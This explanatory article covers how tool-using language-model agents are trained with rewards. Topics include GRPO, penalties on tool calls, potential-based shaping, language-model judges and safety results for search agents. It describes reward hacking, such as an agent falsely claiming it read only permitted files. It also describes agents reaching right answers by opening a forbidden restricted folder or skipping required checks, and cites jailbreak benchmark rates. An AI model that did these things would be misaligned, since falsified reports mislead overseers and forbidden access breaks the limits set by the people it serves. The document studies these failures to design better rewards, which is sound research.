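# Rewarding whole agent runs: penalties on tool use, and language-model judges as the source of reward

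## How agents are trained, and what a reward can look at

A language-model agent is a system in which a large language model works through a task in several steps. The model calls tools, such as a search engine, a file system or a payment service, and reads what they return before it writes the next step. Developers train such agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

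The reward can depend only on the agent's final answer, or also on the steps it took to get there. The choice matters most when an agent can get a good result in ways its developers don't want, such as reading a file it has no permission to read. Scoring the steps takes more work than scoring an answer, because somebody has to decide which steps count. Often a second language model also has to read and judge the whole run, and it can make mistakes.

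### One short run

Suppose an engineer asks an office agent when the company's contract with a supplier, Norvane, ends. The agent has two tools, one that searches the company's shared drive and one that opens a file. Its instructions forbid it to open anything in the legal department's restricted folder.

1. The model writes a line of reasoning (it needs the contract's start date and length) and then a tool call, a search for "Norvane contract end date".
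2. The search returns two hits: a supplier summary that every employee may read, and the signed contract, which sits in the restricted folder.
3. The model reasons that the summary should give the term, and calls the second tool to open it.
4. The text of the file comes back: signed to start on 1 March 2025, for 24 months.
5. The model answers: 28 February 2027.

Mechanically, this is text generation with interruptions. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a training recipe that later work on search agents takes as its reference, lets the model write tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes) until it finishes a search query. Software outside the model then extracts the query, runs it, inserts the results into the text between two markers and lets the model continue. The loop ends when the model writes an answer or uses up its allowance of actions. If a step contains neither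 a query nor an answer, the software inserts a message that the action was wrong and needs rethinking.

The full record of such an attempt is its trajectory, or run. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, writes it as

$$\tau = (g, s_0, \dots, s_{T-1}, a), \qquad s_t = (h_t, c_t, o_t)$$

where $g$ is the request, $a$ the final answer, and each step $s_t$ consists of a thought $h_t$, a tool call $c_t$ with its arguments, and an observation $o_t$, meaning whatever the tool returned. The contract run has two steps.

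Besides its record, a run has an outcome, which is the state it leaves the world in. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the two with the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may end by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A reward can draw on any of the following.

| Part of the run | In the contract example | A possible test |
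|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 28 February 2027 | Does the date match the reference? |
| End state | The shared drive, unchanged | Did the run edit, delete or send a file? |
| Choice of tool | A search, then a file opening | Did the agent open any source before it answered? |
| Arguments | The path of the supplier summary | Does the path lie outside the restricted folder? |
| Order of calls | Search before opening | Did required checks come before the action they protect? |
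| Number of calls | Two | Did the agent repeat a search for no gain? |
| Written reasoning | The summary should give the term | Does the reasoning fit what the tools returned? |

The last row is the least reliable. A model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer, so *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026), a framework for testing agents, leaves it out of the score and counts only what the agent searched, fetched and cited, and its final answer.

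### From a score to a changed model

Reinforcement learning treats the model being trained as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next token. In each round, the policy attempts the same request several times, and the attempts differ because it picks each token at random according to those probabilities. A scoring procedure gives each attempt a reward. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the tokens in better attempts more probable and those in worse attempts less probable, and the next round starts from the updated model. Reinforcement learning doesn't require examples of correct runs, unlike supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to copy examples.

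"Better" needs a baseline. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped that network and used the average of the attempts at the same question instead. The method goes by the name of Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For a group of $G$ runs with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of run $i$ is

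$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

that is, the run's reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Group sizes vary a good deal. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 attempts per question. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, a system for training agents on small games and a simulated shop, drew 16, and Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, drew 5.

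Suppose an agent attempts the contract question four times, getting the date right twice and wrong twice, for rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four runs get the same reward, whether they are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Jayadas and colleagues centre their argument about reward design on the fact that the spread of rewards within a group drives the update, so the model rarely learns from a reward that rarely differs between runs.

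With a single reward per run, GRPO gives every token the model wrote in that run the same advantage. A pointless third search in a successful run therefore gets the same credit as the useful steps. Training corrects this only over many groups, and only if runs without the extra search do better on average.

Some of the tokens in a run are not the policy's own. The two search hits and the text of the summary came from the shared drive. If the update treated them like the rest, a good reward would make the policy likelier to write such passages itself; in the words of Jayadas and colleagues, training would teach it to predict "corpus text it never chose". Trainers therefore mask tool output from the update. Jin and colleagues do so with an indicator $I_{i,t}$ that is 1 for a token the model wrote and 0 for a token a tool returned, and the quantity that training maximises becomes

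$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{\sum_t I_{i,t}}\sum_{t} I_{i,t}\,\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of the token under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. The clip removes the incentive to move that ratio further once it has shifted by more than $\varepsilon$ in the direction the advantage favours (Jayadas and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2). The last term, with weight $\beta$, penalises the policy $\pi_\theta$ for drifting from a reference copy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, often the model as it was before training. Masking affects only this update, so the tool results stay in the text the model reads, and a scorer may read them as well.

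### Rewards on answers and rewards on runs

An answer-only reward depends only on the final answer or the end state. *Search-R1*, for example, gives a reward of 1 if the answer matches the reference string and 0 if it doesn't. τ²-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers of shops and airlines, similarly bases its score on the final state of the database and what the agent finally told the customer. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) lists what this kind of scoring leaves out, such as whether the agent asked for the confirmations its rules require, or did a calculation without the calculator tool the rules prescribe.

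A second run of the contract agent departs from the first at step 3. It opens the signed contract in the restricted folder, reads the same term there, and answers 28 February 2027. The request and the answer are the same in both runs, and neither run changes the drive, so every answer-only reward gives both the same number. Mohammadi describes the same problem at a support desk, where an agent refunds the correct amount without first making the required eligibility check, and sends the customer the same reply as an agent that made the check. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls this corrupt success. Flynt calls it state-invalid correctness. One of his cases is a question about what an employee could have known on 5 March, which an agent answers from a report dated 12 March.

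Training also reinforces runs equally when they earn the same reward. If the signed contract gives the right date more reliably than the summary, runs that open the contract will score well more often, and training will push the policy toward opening the restricted folder, although nobody asked for that.

A trajectory-level reward depends on the intermediate steps as well as on the final answer. It need not arrive step by step. In *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) the agent gets its whole reward at the end of the run, as a weighted sum over criteria,

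$$R(\tau) = \sum_i \lambda_i R_i(\tau)$$

in which completing the task carries the most importance and the use of specific tools is among the rest. (The word has a looser use too. Wang and colleagues call their training trajectory-level because it optimises whole multi-turn runs, and that holds even where the reward reflects only success.)

Many rewards include a step penalty, a negative term that the designer attaches to a particular tool call or to the number of calls. The purpose is often to discourage unnecessary calls. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes penalties for redundant searches and over-reliance on tools, and *PiCA* (2026), a method for search agents, adds efficiency penalties to its rewards for useful steps and for the final result. A designer can also use a penalty to forbid an action, for example by subtracting 0.5 from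 any run that opens a restricted file. Another option is a gate, which multiplies success by a factor that falls to zero on any violation, as *Beyond Task Completion* does when it measures agents. For the contract question, these choices give the following rewards, with the GRPO advantage in brackets.

| Run | Answer-only | Penalty of 0.5 | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: right date, permitted file | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (+1.51) | 1 (+1.73) |
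| B: right date, restricted file | 1 (+1.00) | 0.5 (+0.30) | 0 (−0.58) |
| C and D: wrong date, permitted file | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−0.90) | 0 (−0.58) |

Run B still has a positive advantage under the penalty, so training makes opening the restricted file more likely, though less strongly than it would without the penalty. To discourage that step, the penalty has to push B's reward below the group's average, which in this group requires a penalty above two thirds. If C and D had also found the right date, a penalty of any size would have given B an advantage of −1.73, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size. The same penalty can therefore discourage a step on easy questions and fail to do so on hard ones. The gate has a different drawback. It gives B the same reward as the runs that got the date wrong, so the reward doesn't distinguish a right answer reached by breaking the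 rule from a wrong answer reached within it.

A designer can also choose which part of the run a penalty applies to. A penalty added to the run's total reward affects every token the model wrote. *DeepSeekMath* describes an alternative where each step has its own reward, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards of its own step and the later ones. A penalty for opening the file then affects the tokens up to and including that call, but not the answer after it. However, step rewards can change which behaviour is optimal, and *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) works out when they do.

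### Where the score comes from

The number itself can come from a programmatic check, a trained reward model or a frozen judge.

A programmatic check is code. For the contract run, it could compare the path of each opened file with the restricted folder, without using a language model. Anthropic sketches a more detailed check for a customer refund, in which code confirms that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than 100, sent a confirmation and finished within ten turns. (Anthropic's example is about testing agents, but a trainer can turn the same checks into a reward.) Such code takes little compute and gives the same verdict every time. But it works only where someone has written the rules in a form a program can test, and it misses anything the rules don't cover. In Flynt's framework, the testable rules concern access rights, time stamps and the places an agent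 must search before it claims that something doesn't exist. Mohammadi's checker has eight rules, including ones on the order of calls and the amounts refunded, but none applies to the text of the reply, so an agent can add an invented promise to the customer without breaking any of them.

A trained reward model is a network trained to output a score, for instance on many human choices between pairs of answers. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on this kind of training, says that a learned judge teaches a model taste while a program teaches it judgment. Reward models can also score individual steps. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), which deals with agents that analyse data, uses a reward model to score each step of a run, then takes the sum or mean of those scores as the reward for the whole run. Jin and colleagues avoided trained reward models for *Search-R1*,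 citing the extra computation and language models' sensitivity to the particular form of a reward in large-scale training.

A frozen judge is a language model whose weights stay fixed while the policy learns from it. It reads all or part of a run under written instructions and returns a verdict, which the trainer converts into a reward. *DeepSeekMath* also tried repeatedly retraining its reward model on fresh output from the policy mixed with 10 per cent of older data, because an old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise a changed policy. A frozen judge is not retrained, so it will not learn to correct an error that the policy has come to exploit. Even with fixed weights, the judge can give different verdicts on the same run if it samples its output at random, and developers can rewrite its instructions at any time.

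What the judge reads matters as much as which model it is. A judge that sees only the request and the reply produces an answer-only reward and can't tell the two contract runs apart, while one that sees every step at least could. Some judges, such as the one in *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, also get information the agent doesn't have about the correct way to solve the task.

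The instructions are often a rubric, a written list of criteria, usually weighted, that the judge uses to score an answer or a run. For the contract question, a rubric might award two points for the right date, one for naming the source and minus three for opening a restricted file. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the resulting reward as $\sum_k w_k\, s(c_k, x, y)$, where $s(c_k, x, y)$ is the score of response $y$ to request $x$ on criterion $c_k$, and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight. Trainers also combine the scores in other ways.

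Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing better at what the designers wanted it to measure. For example, if the judge reads only a contract agent's reply, the agent could learn to end every answer by saying that it consulted only permitted files, and earn the points for compliance even if it had opened others.

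## What theory says about rewarding the steps as well as the answer

The simplest trajectory-level reward takes the reward for the answer and subtracts a penalty for each step the designer objects to:

$$R(\tau) = C(\tau) - \sum_t p(c_t)$$

Here $C(\tau)$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The penalty on tool call $c_t$ is $p(c_t)$, which is zero for calls the designer doesn't want to discourage. Before training an agent, a designer can work out much of what it will learn from such a reward.

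### The break-even rule

Suppose a correct answer adds 1 to the reward and each call subtracts 0.1. If the agent answers now, it is right with probability $q_0$, and if it makes one more call first, with probability $q_1$. Its expected reward from that point is $q_0$ without the call and $q_1 - 0.1$ with it, so the call increases expected reward only if it raises the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. For example, an agent with a 60 per cent chance of having the contract date right should search again only if the search would raise that chance above 70 per cent.

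Training with a penalty on an action still favours that action whenever it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than the penalty. This is what the designer wants if the penalty is meant to save money, but it makes the penalty weak as a prohibition. Suppose the contract agent has a 20 per cent chance of finding the right date in the permitted files and a 95 per cent chance in the restricted one. If a correct answer brings a reward of 1 and opening the restricted file carries a penalty of 0.1, the expected reward is 0.85 for opening it and 0.2 for staying out. The penalty must be at least 1 to ensure that no gain in accuracy can exceed it.

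The rule uses the current policy's probabilities, which can cause trouble early in training. A model that still handles its search tool badly may gain only three points from a search, so the penalty trains it to stop searching before it has learned to search well. Calls that help only in combination have a similar problem. Finding a file adds nothing until the agent opens it, so the two calls together must add 20 points to justify their penalties.

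Some training methods directly estimate how much using tools helps. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025), a method for models that work on images with tools, compares attempts made with and without the tools. If the attempts with tools succeed more often, and at most one attempt without them succeeds, the difference becomes a reward for using the tools. *LightSearcher* (2025) penalises surplus searches only on questions the model can answer from memory, where searching adds least.

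A flat penalty per call also discourages agents from attempting long tasks. At 0.1 per call, a correct run that needs twelve calls scores −0.2, while a run that gives up immediately scores 0. *CARE-PO* (2026), a method for controlling how many calls agents make, therefore multiplies the value of the result by an efficiency factor, so that a failed run always scores below a successful one. It measures usage relative to a budget for each task, which the trainer estimates beforehand and then keeps fixed. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) still subtracts a penalty, but only after an agent exceeds the expected number of calls by half, so an agent expected to make four calls can make six without penalty.

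### Penalties inside a GRPO group

The break-even rule is based on expected reward, whereas GRPO uses a run's reward relative to its group. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes the effect of a penalty.

Take four runs on the same request: right and clean, right with one unsafe call, wrong and clean, wrong with one unsafe call. With a penalty $\lambda$ on the unsafe call, the rewards are $1$, $1-\lambda$, $0$ and $-\lambda$. Their mean is $(1-\lambda)/2$ and their standard deviation $\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}/2$, so the advantages are

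$$\frac{1+\lambda}{\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}},\quad \frac{1-\lambda}{\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}},\quad -\frac{1-\lambda}{\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}},\quad -\frac{1+\lambda}{\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}}$$

| Run | No penalty | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, clean | +1.00 | +1.09 | +1.34 | +1.41 | +1.34 |
| Right, unsafe call | +1.00 | +0.90 | +0.45 | 0 | −0.45 |
| Wrong, clean | −1.00 | −0.90 | −0.45 | 0 | +0.45 |
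| Wrong, unsafe call | −1.00 | −1.09 | −1.34 | −1.41 | −1.34 |

With a penalty of 0.1, training reinforces the correct run that made an unsafe call almost as strongly as the correct run that didn't. The correct but unsafe run's advantage turns negative only when the penalty exceeds 1. The wrong but clean run always has an equal and opposite advantage, so any penalty large enough to discourage the correct but unsafe run also reinforces the wrong but clean one.

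Training favors the unsafe call a little less than the table suggests. The call occurs in two runs, with advantages of +0.90 and −1.09, so if it looks much the same in both, the net effect is to discourage it slightly. This agrees with the break-even rule, since the call doesn't improve the chance of success in this group. The danger is greater when unsafe calls occur mostly in successful runs, because then few failures offset the credit.

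If instead all four runs find the right date and one makes an unsafe call, the size of the penalty cancels, as in the contract example. The unsafe run's reward is $3\lambda/4$ below the mean and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{3}\lambda/4$, so its advantage is $-\sqrt{3}$, or about −1.73. In general, if $k$ of $G$ correct runs are unsafe, each unsafe run has an advantage of $-\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$, which is −3.87 for one run in sixteen. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives the same cancellation for a small extra reward in groups whose answers all agree. It uses the sample standard deviation, which changes −1.73 to −1.5, and notes that the cancellation fails once the spread in rewards is as small as the constant that software adds to the denominator.

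So the size of a penalty matters only in groups that mix right and wrong answers, where it is weighed against the reward for the answer. As the agent improves, more groups become all correct, and in those groups even a tiny penalty takes full effect. The penalty's influence therefore grows during training even if its coefficient stays fixed.

That may suit a safety penalty, but it can spoil a penalty meant to save effort. *Learning When to Think* (2026) describes a discount for long reasoning that creates tiny differences among correct answers. Normalisation scales these up to full-sized advantages, so training goes into shortening correct answers instead of solving harder problems. Normalisation also affects groups in which every run fails. If four failed runs made 1, 3, 3 and 5 calls, a penalty per call gives them advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, and training reinforces the run that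 stopped after one call.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports a collapse of this kind in language-model agents that received a small extra reward at each step for prediction. In groups where every run failed, normalisation cancelled the coefficient of that reward. Training collapsed every time, and varying the coefficient over a tenfold range made no difference. Comparison runs with the same normalisation and a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions never collapsed. Amplification alone evidently doesn't cause collapse, and much depends on which behaviour the amplified reward favours.

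*Learning When to Think* subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. With a penalty of 0.1, the one unsafe run in a group of four correct runs then gets −0.075, and the runs in the mixed group get +0.55, +0.45, −0.45 and −0.55. The penalty therefore has the same size relative to the reward for a correct answer in both groups. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with the division, a group of two runs keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards.

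*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) instead calibrates the coefficient so that a top-scoring answer of average length never gets a negative advantage. The method doesn't guarantee this for every good answer, because that isn't possible. If 15 of 16 answers are correct, for example, some of the longer ones may fall below the mean reward.

### Added rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

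Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards can guide learning without changing what the agent should finally do. They assign a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state $s$ the agent can be in. For a move from $s$ to $s'$ they add

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards (1 if they count in full). Every policy that is best with this addition is also best without it, and the other way round. With $\gamma = 1$ the reason is easy to see. The differences telescope, so over a whole run they add up to the final potential minus the initial one. If the potential is zero at the end of every run, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, and nothing the agent does can change that. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: apart from positive rescaling of the reward, any other transformation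 can make a worse policy optimal, unless one assumes more about the environment.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the failure with a bicycle. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction. A forward move now earns 2 and a backward move earns −1, so a rider who keeps circling earns more than one who arrives. Randløv and Alstrøm had seen this in a 1998 experiment. They rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius. Basing the added reward on a potential removes the gain from circling, because moving back subtracts the 3 that moving forward added. Slides from Brown University (2024) state the general test that the added rewards must sum to zero around any loop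 that returns to the same state.

A tool penalty fails the test, because an agent whose search leaves the shared drive unchanged returns to the same state with 0.1 less reward. A language agent arguably never returns to the same state, since the record of its run keeps growing, and the penalty can then be written as a difference in potential, with $\Phi = -\lambda n$ after $n$ calls. But the final potential is then $-\lambda n$ instead of zero, and meeting the condition would require adding every penalty back at the end.

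A safety rule is meant to change which policy is best. If the policy with the highest success rate opens the restricted file, a reward that leaves the best policy unchanged can't enforce a rule against opening it. Bonuses for good steps, however, often change the best policy by accident. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a bonus given at every step can favour longer runs or delay the end of the task.

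The end condition is easy to miss. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) train an agent to talk with a simulated dementia patient and reward each turn by how far the patient's distress and resistance fall. They describe these rewards as potential-based and claim that, in raw form, they preserve the best policy. But the distress rewards of a run add up to the patient's initial distress minus the final distress. The final distress depends on what the agent did, so the rewards change the objective, though leaving the patient calmer is surely a sensible goal for a caregiver.

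Under GRPO, all runs in a group start from the same prompt, so a proper potential adds the same total to each run, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. Potential-based shaping therefore has an effect only if the trainer assigns the differences in potential to individual steps. *TACO* (2026), a method for tool-using agents, has a suitable signal. It scores a trial answer before and after a tool call and credits the call with the change. It offers the theorem as an argument for the signal's form but claims no guarantee for the whole method, because it applies the signal under GRPO's normalisation and the trial answer only approximates the value of a state. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves a version of the theorem for runs of limited length but sets the potential to zero in its experiments, which leaves only a reward on the final result.

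### A limit in place of a price

A designer may want unsafe calls to be rare without knowing how many right answers one such call is worth. The designer can then state the limit directly:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[C(\tau)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[U(\tau)] \le d$$

where $U(\tau)$ is the number of unsafe calls in a run and $d$ the average the designer will tolerate. The usual solution turns the limit back into a penalty $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier, and adjusts it after every batch of runs:

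$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta(\bar U - d)\big)$$

Here $\bar U$ is the average number of unsafe calls in the batch and $\eta$ is a step size. With a limit of $d = 0.01$, $\eta = 1$ and an average of 0.06, the penalty rises by 0.05. It keeps rising while the agent exceeds the limit and falls when the agent is below it. The break-even rule still applies at each moment, but the designer no longer has to guess the penalty. Safe RLHF, a 2024 method for training chat models, uses this kind of formulation, with one learned model for helpfulness and another for harm.

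The limit applies to the average, so single runs can still contain an unsafe call. Setting $d$ to zero doesn't solve this neatly, because the multiplier $\lambda$ can then only rise, and a few unavoidable false alarms will keep pushing it up throughout training. GRPO's normalisation also cancels $\lambda$, like any other coefficient, in groups where every run is correct, unless the trainer computes separate advantages for success and unsafe calls and applies $\lambda$ afterwards.

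Song and colleagues use a veto, in which a separate judge checks each run for safety violations and a violating run has its computed advantage replaced by a fixed $-\lambda$ on every turn. Applied to answer-only advantages in the mixed group above, this gives +1, $-\lambda$, −1 and $-\lambda$. Training now discourages the unsafe success and doesn't reinforce the clean failure, which no penalty inside the reward could achieve. A violating run is guaranteed to rank below every clean one only if $\lambda$ is above 5, because the other advantages combine five components that each lie between −1 and 1. Song and colleagues say that this ranking always holds. The veto also means that one false alarm from the judge makes training discourage every turn of a good run.

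### Where in the run the penalty lands

If an agent searches well, opens the restricted file and reports the right date, only opening the file is a bad step. But in the mixed group, a penalty of 2 on the run's total gives all three steps the same −0.45.

Suppose instead that the right answer gives +1 to every token, and a separate term $-w$ applies only to the tokens of the unsafe call. The search and the answer keep +1, and the call gets $1-w$. $w$ must still be above 1 to make the call's advantage negative, because the call also gets the +1 for the right answer. But the penalty no longer lowers the advantage of the good steps, and the wrong, clean run stays at −1.

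This requires knowing which call was at fault. Code that checks file paths can identify the call, but a judge that returns one verdict per run can't, and a judge that has to name the step may name the wrong one. Penalizing only the tokens of the call may also be too narrow, since the agent often settles on a bad action in the reasoning before it. *DeepSeekMath* addresses this by counting later step rewards toward earlier tokens.

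Turn-level variants of GRPO compare turns as well as runs. Song and colleagues compare the reward for turn 4, for example, with the rewards for turn 4 in the other runs, and add the result to an advantage for the whole run. The turn rewards come from the simulator's annotations through a fixed lookup, so scoring a turn doesn't require a call to a judge. One weakness is that the comparison partly reflects how hard the turn was, because runs diverge. By turn 4, one patient may be calm and another shouting.

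Song and colleagues keep the reward components separate because different runs can have the same total. With a penalty of 1 for an unsafe call, a right answer with an unsafe call and a wrong answer without one both score 0. They also replace the usual normalisation with ranks to protect tied runs. If seven of eight runs score 0 on a turn and one scores 1, standard normalisation gives each of the seven −0.38. Song and colleagues say ranks avoid this, but their formula still gives each of the seven −0.14, so ranks only reduce the effect.

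### A judge that gives every run the same score

If a judge adds the same score $c$ to every run in a group, the mean rises by $c$ and the advantages don't change. The score then doesn't help rank the runs, however high it is or however heavily the trainer weights it. If the runs also earn equal rewards for their answers, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

In practice, a language-model judge can give almost every sample the same score. In *Correct Is Not Enough*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to write reasoning that a second, fixed model turns into code. In one variant, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored the reasoning against a rubric and gave 573 of 600 samples the top score. The trainer multiplied that score by how much the reasoning raised the fixed model's success rate. Because the score was nearly constant, differences in reward came almost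 entirely from the second factor. After training, the system solved 51.5 per cent of the test problems, compared with 52.3 per cent when the reward was for working code alone and 54.9 per cent with a reward model trained to tell good reasoning from subtly flawed reasoning. The judge clearly didn't help, though the gap between the first two figures is small.

A judge whose scores are almost constant can do more harm than one whose scores never vary. If it gives the top score 95.5 per cent of the time, and the lower scores occur at random, about one in six groups of four will contain at least one lower score. When the rest of the reward is equal, a run scored 0.9 in a group with three runs scored 1.0 gets an advantage of −1.73, even if the lower score was a mistake.

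*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats a score as true quality plus noise and concludes that normalisation does harm when scores are noisy and close together. In its experiments, which used a learned reward model, leaving out the division improved both the quality and the variety of the answers. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related bound, in which the noise in a prompt's update is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards. One remedy is to drop prompts whose rewards vary little. When Wang and colleagues discarded the half with the least varied rewards, PPO training in a small game, which had collapsed after about 100 steps, no longer collapsed. The benefit with GRPO was modest.

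### Answers only, or steps as well

One argument for rewarding only the answer is reliability. Code can often check an answer or an end state, and it applies the same criteria every time, however confident the agent sounds. Answer-only reward also lets the agent choose its method, so it gets full credit if it reaches the answer by a shorter route than its designers expected.

Each term added to the reward also gives the agent another way to game it. *Synthesize and Reward* credits an agent for covering the tool calls in a reference solution. Extra calls raise the chance of a match, so the paper had to add its penalty on tool use. The credit also ignores the values the agent fills in, so a call with the right fields but the wrong values gets full credit.

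However, answer-only reward provides no signal when every run in a group fails, which on hard tasks may be most groups. It also reinforces whatever precedes a right answer, including, as Han and colleagues object, reasoning that is right for the wrong reasons. Wang and colleagues found that agents rewarded only for success wrote reasoning that didn't match the state of the game. The objection is even stronger for safety, as the restricted contract file showed.

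An often-cited result in favour of judging steps comes from mathematics, where Lightman and colleagues had people mark each step of a solution and trained a verifier on the marks. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the improvement over a verifier trained on final answers at about 8 per cent. The verifier assessed finished solutions, so this is only indirect evidence about using step scores to train an agent.

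Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, asked whether learning from outcomes is harder in principle. In their setting every step has a reward. Process supervision reveals each of these, and outcome supervision only their sum. They fit a step-by-step reward function to the sums by least squares and use it to fill in the missing step rewards. For any policy $\pi$, the error in its estimated value is then at most of the order of

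$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathsf{sa}}\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{|\mathcal{D}|}}$$

with $H$ steps per run, $|\mathcal{D}|$ recorded runs, $|\mathcal{R}|$ candidate reward functions and a probability $\delta$ that the bound fails. $C_{\mathsf{sa}}$ measures coverage: how much more often $\pi$ takes some action in some state than the recorded runs did. Outcome supervision is then no harder than process supervision, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps. Those factors can be large in practice. With coverage fixed, runs twice as long need eight times the data for the same guarantee.

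Jia and colleagues show that if many recorded runs pass through the same states, errors on different steps mostly can't cancel in the sum and go unnoticed. An error before a shared state would have to cancel against the errors in every continuation after it, which is possible only if those errors are all nearly the same.

They also examine which step rewards can safely be derived from outcomes. One safe option is to reward each step by how much it raises any chosen policy's expected result above that policy's average from the same state. The best policy under this reward is also the best under the original one, because the method amounts to potential-based shaping with the chosen policy's expected result as the potential. A common practice is to reward each step by the expected result itself. This rewards the agent repeatedly for being in a promising position, and it can produce a policy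 that falls short of the best by a third of the maximum reward.

The theorem on outcome supervision makes assumptions that agent training often violates. It assumes a fixed set of recorded runs, but GRPO samples new runs from a changing policy, a case Jia and colleagues leave open. The true reward must also be among the candidates. Finally, different runs must pass through the same states. If the state is the whole text so far, this stops happening once two runs differ by a word, because their texts can never become the same again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that at the token level their coverage measure essentially reduces to coverage of whole runs, which can be exponentially worse.

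Finally, the sum must already include everything the designer cares about. A judge that reads the whole run and returns one score, with three points subtracted for opening the restricted file, provides outcome supervision in this sense. A string match on the date provides the sum of a different reward, one with no penalty for opening the file, so the penalty can't be learned from any amount of that data.

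## Training experiments that penalise individual tool calls

Most of the published experiments on step penalties train small open models to search. The penalty may apply to unsafe queries, searches that add nothing, or calls with errors. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) gave the agent a small reward for each safe query and a larger penalty for each unsafe one, using a frozen judge to tell them apart.

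### How search changes answers to harmful requests

Before any safety training, Zhan and colleagues measured how often search agents give harmful answers. They used 919 harmful requests from the Redteaming Resistance Benchmark, 313 from StrongREJECT and 500 from WildTeaming, whose prompts disguise the request, for instance as role play. The agents could search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia up to three times. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, judged the answers. The table gives the percentage of answers it judged unsafe on each test, in that order.

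| Model | Without search | As a search agent | After answer-only training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 29.8 / 31.3 / 87.0 | 39.8 / 52.7 / 87.5 | 51.4 / 63.5 / 88.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.2 / 14.3 / 81.7 | 29.1 / 27.3 / 83.9 | 32.4 / 36.3 / 87.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.5 / 8.8 / 68.5 | 11.8 / 7.9 / 69.1 | – |
| Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B | 5.9 / 1.9 / 56.3 | 12.7 / 11.2 / 54.9 | – |

The answer-only training followed *Search-R1* and used factual questions with no harmful requests, yet harmful rates rose on all three tests for both models. The rises on WildTeaming are small, probably because its disguised prompts already work on most models without search. Giving the 14B model a search tool, however, moved its harmful rates by only about a point in either direction. Search may therefore reduce safety less in larger models, but one model is weak evidence for that.

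The judge also labelled every search query as safe or unsafe. On the two tests with undisguised requests, harmful answers were least common when the agent didn't search and most common when it wrote at least one unsafe query. Zhan and colleagues report a correlation of 0.75 between searching, especially with unsafe queries, and harmful answers. This doesn't establish that unsafe queries cause harmful answers, because a blatantly harmful request could easily produce both.

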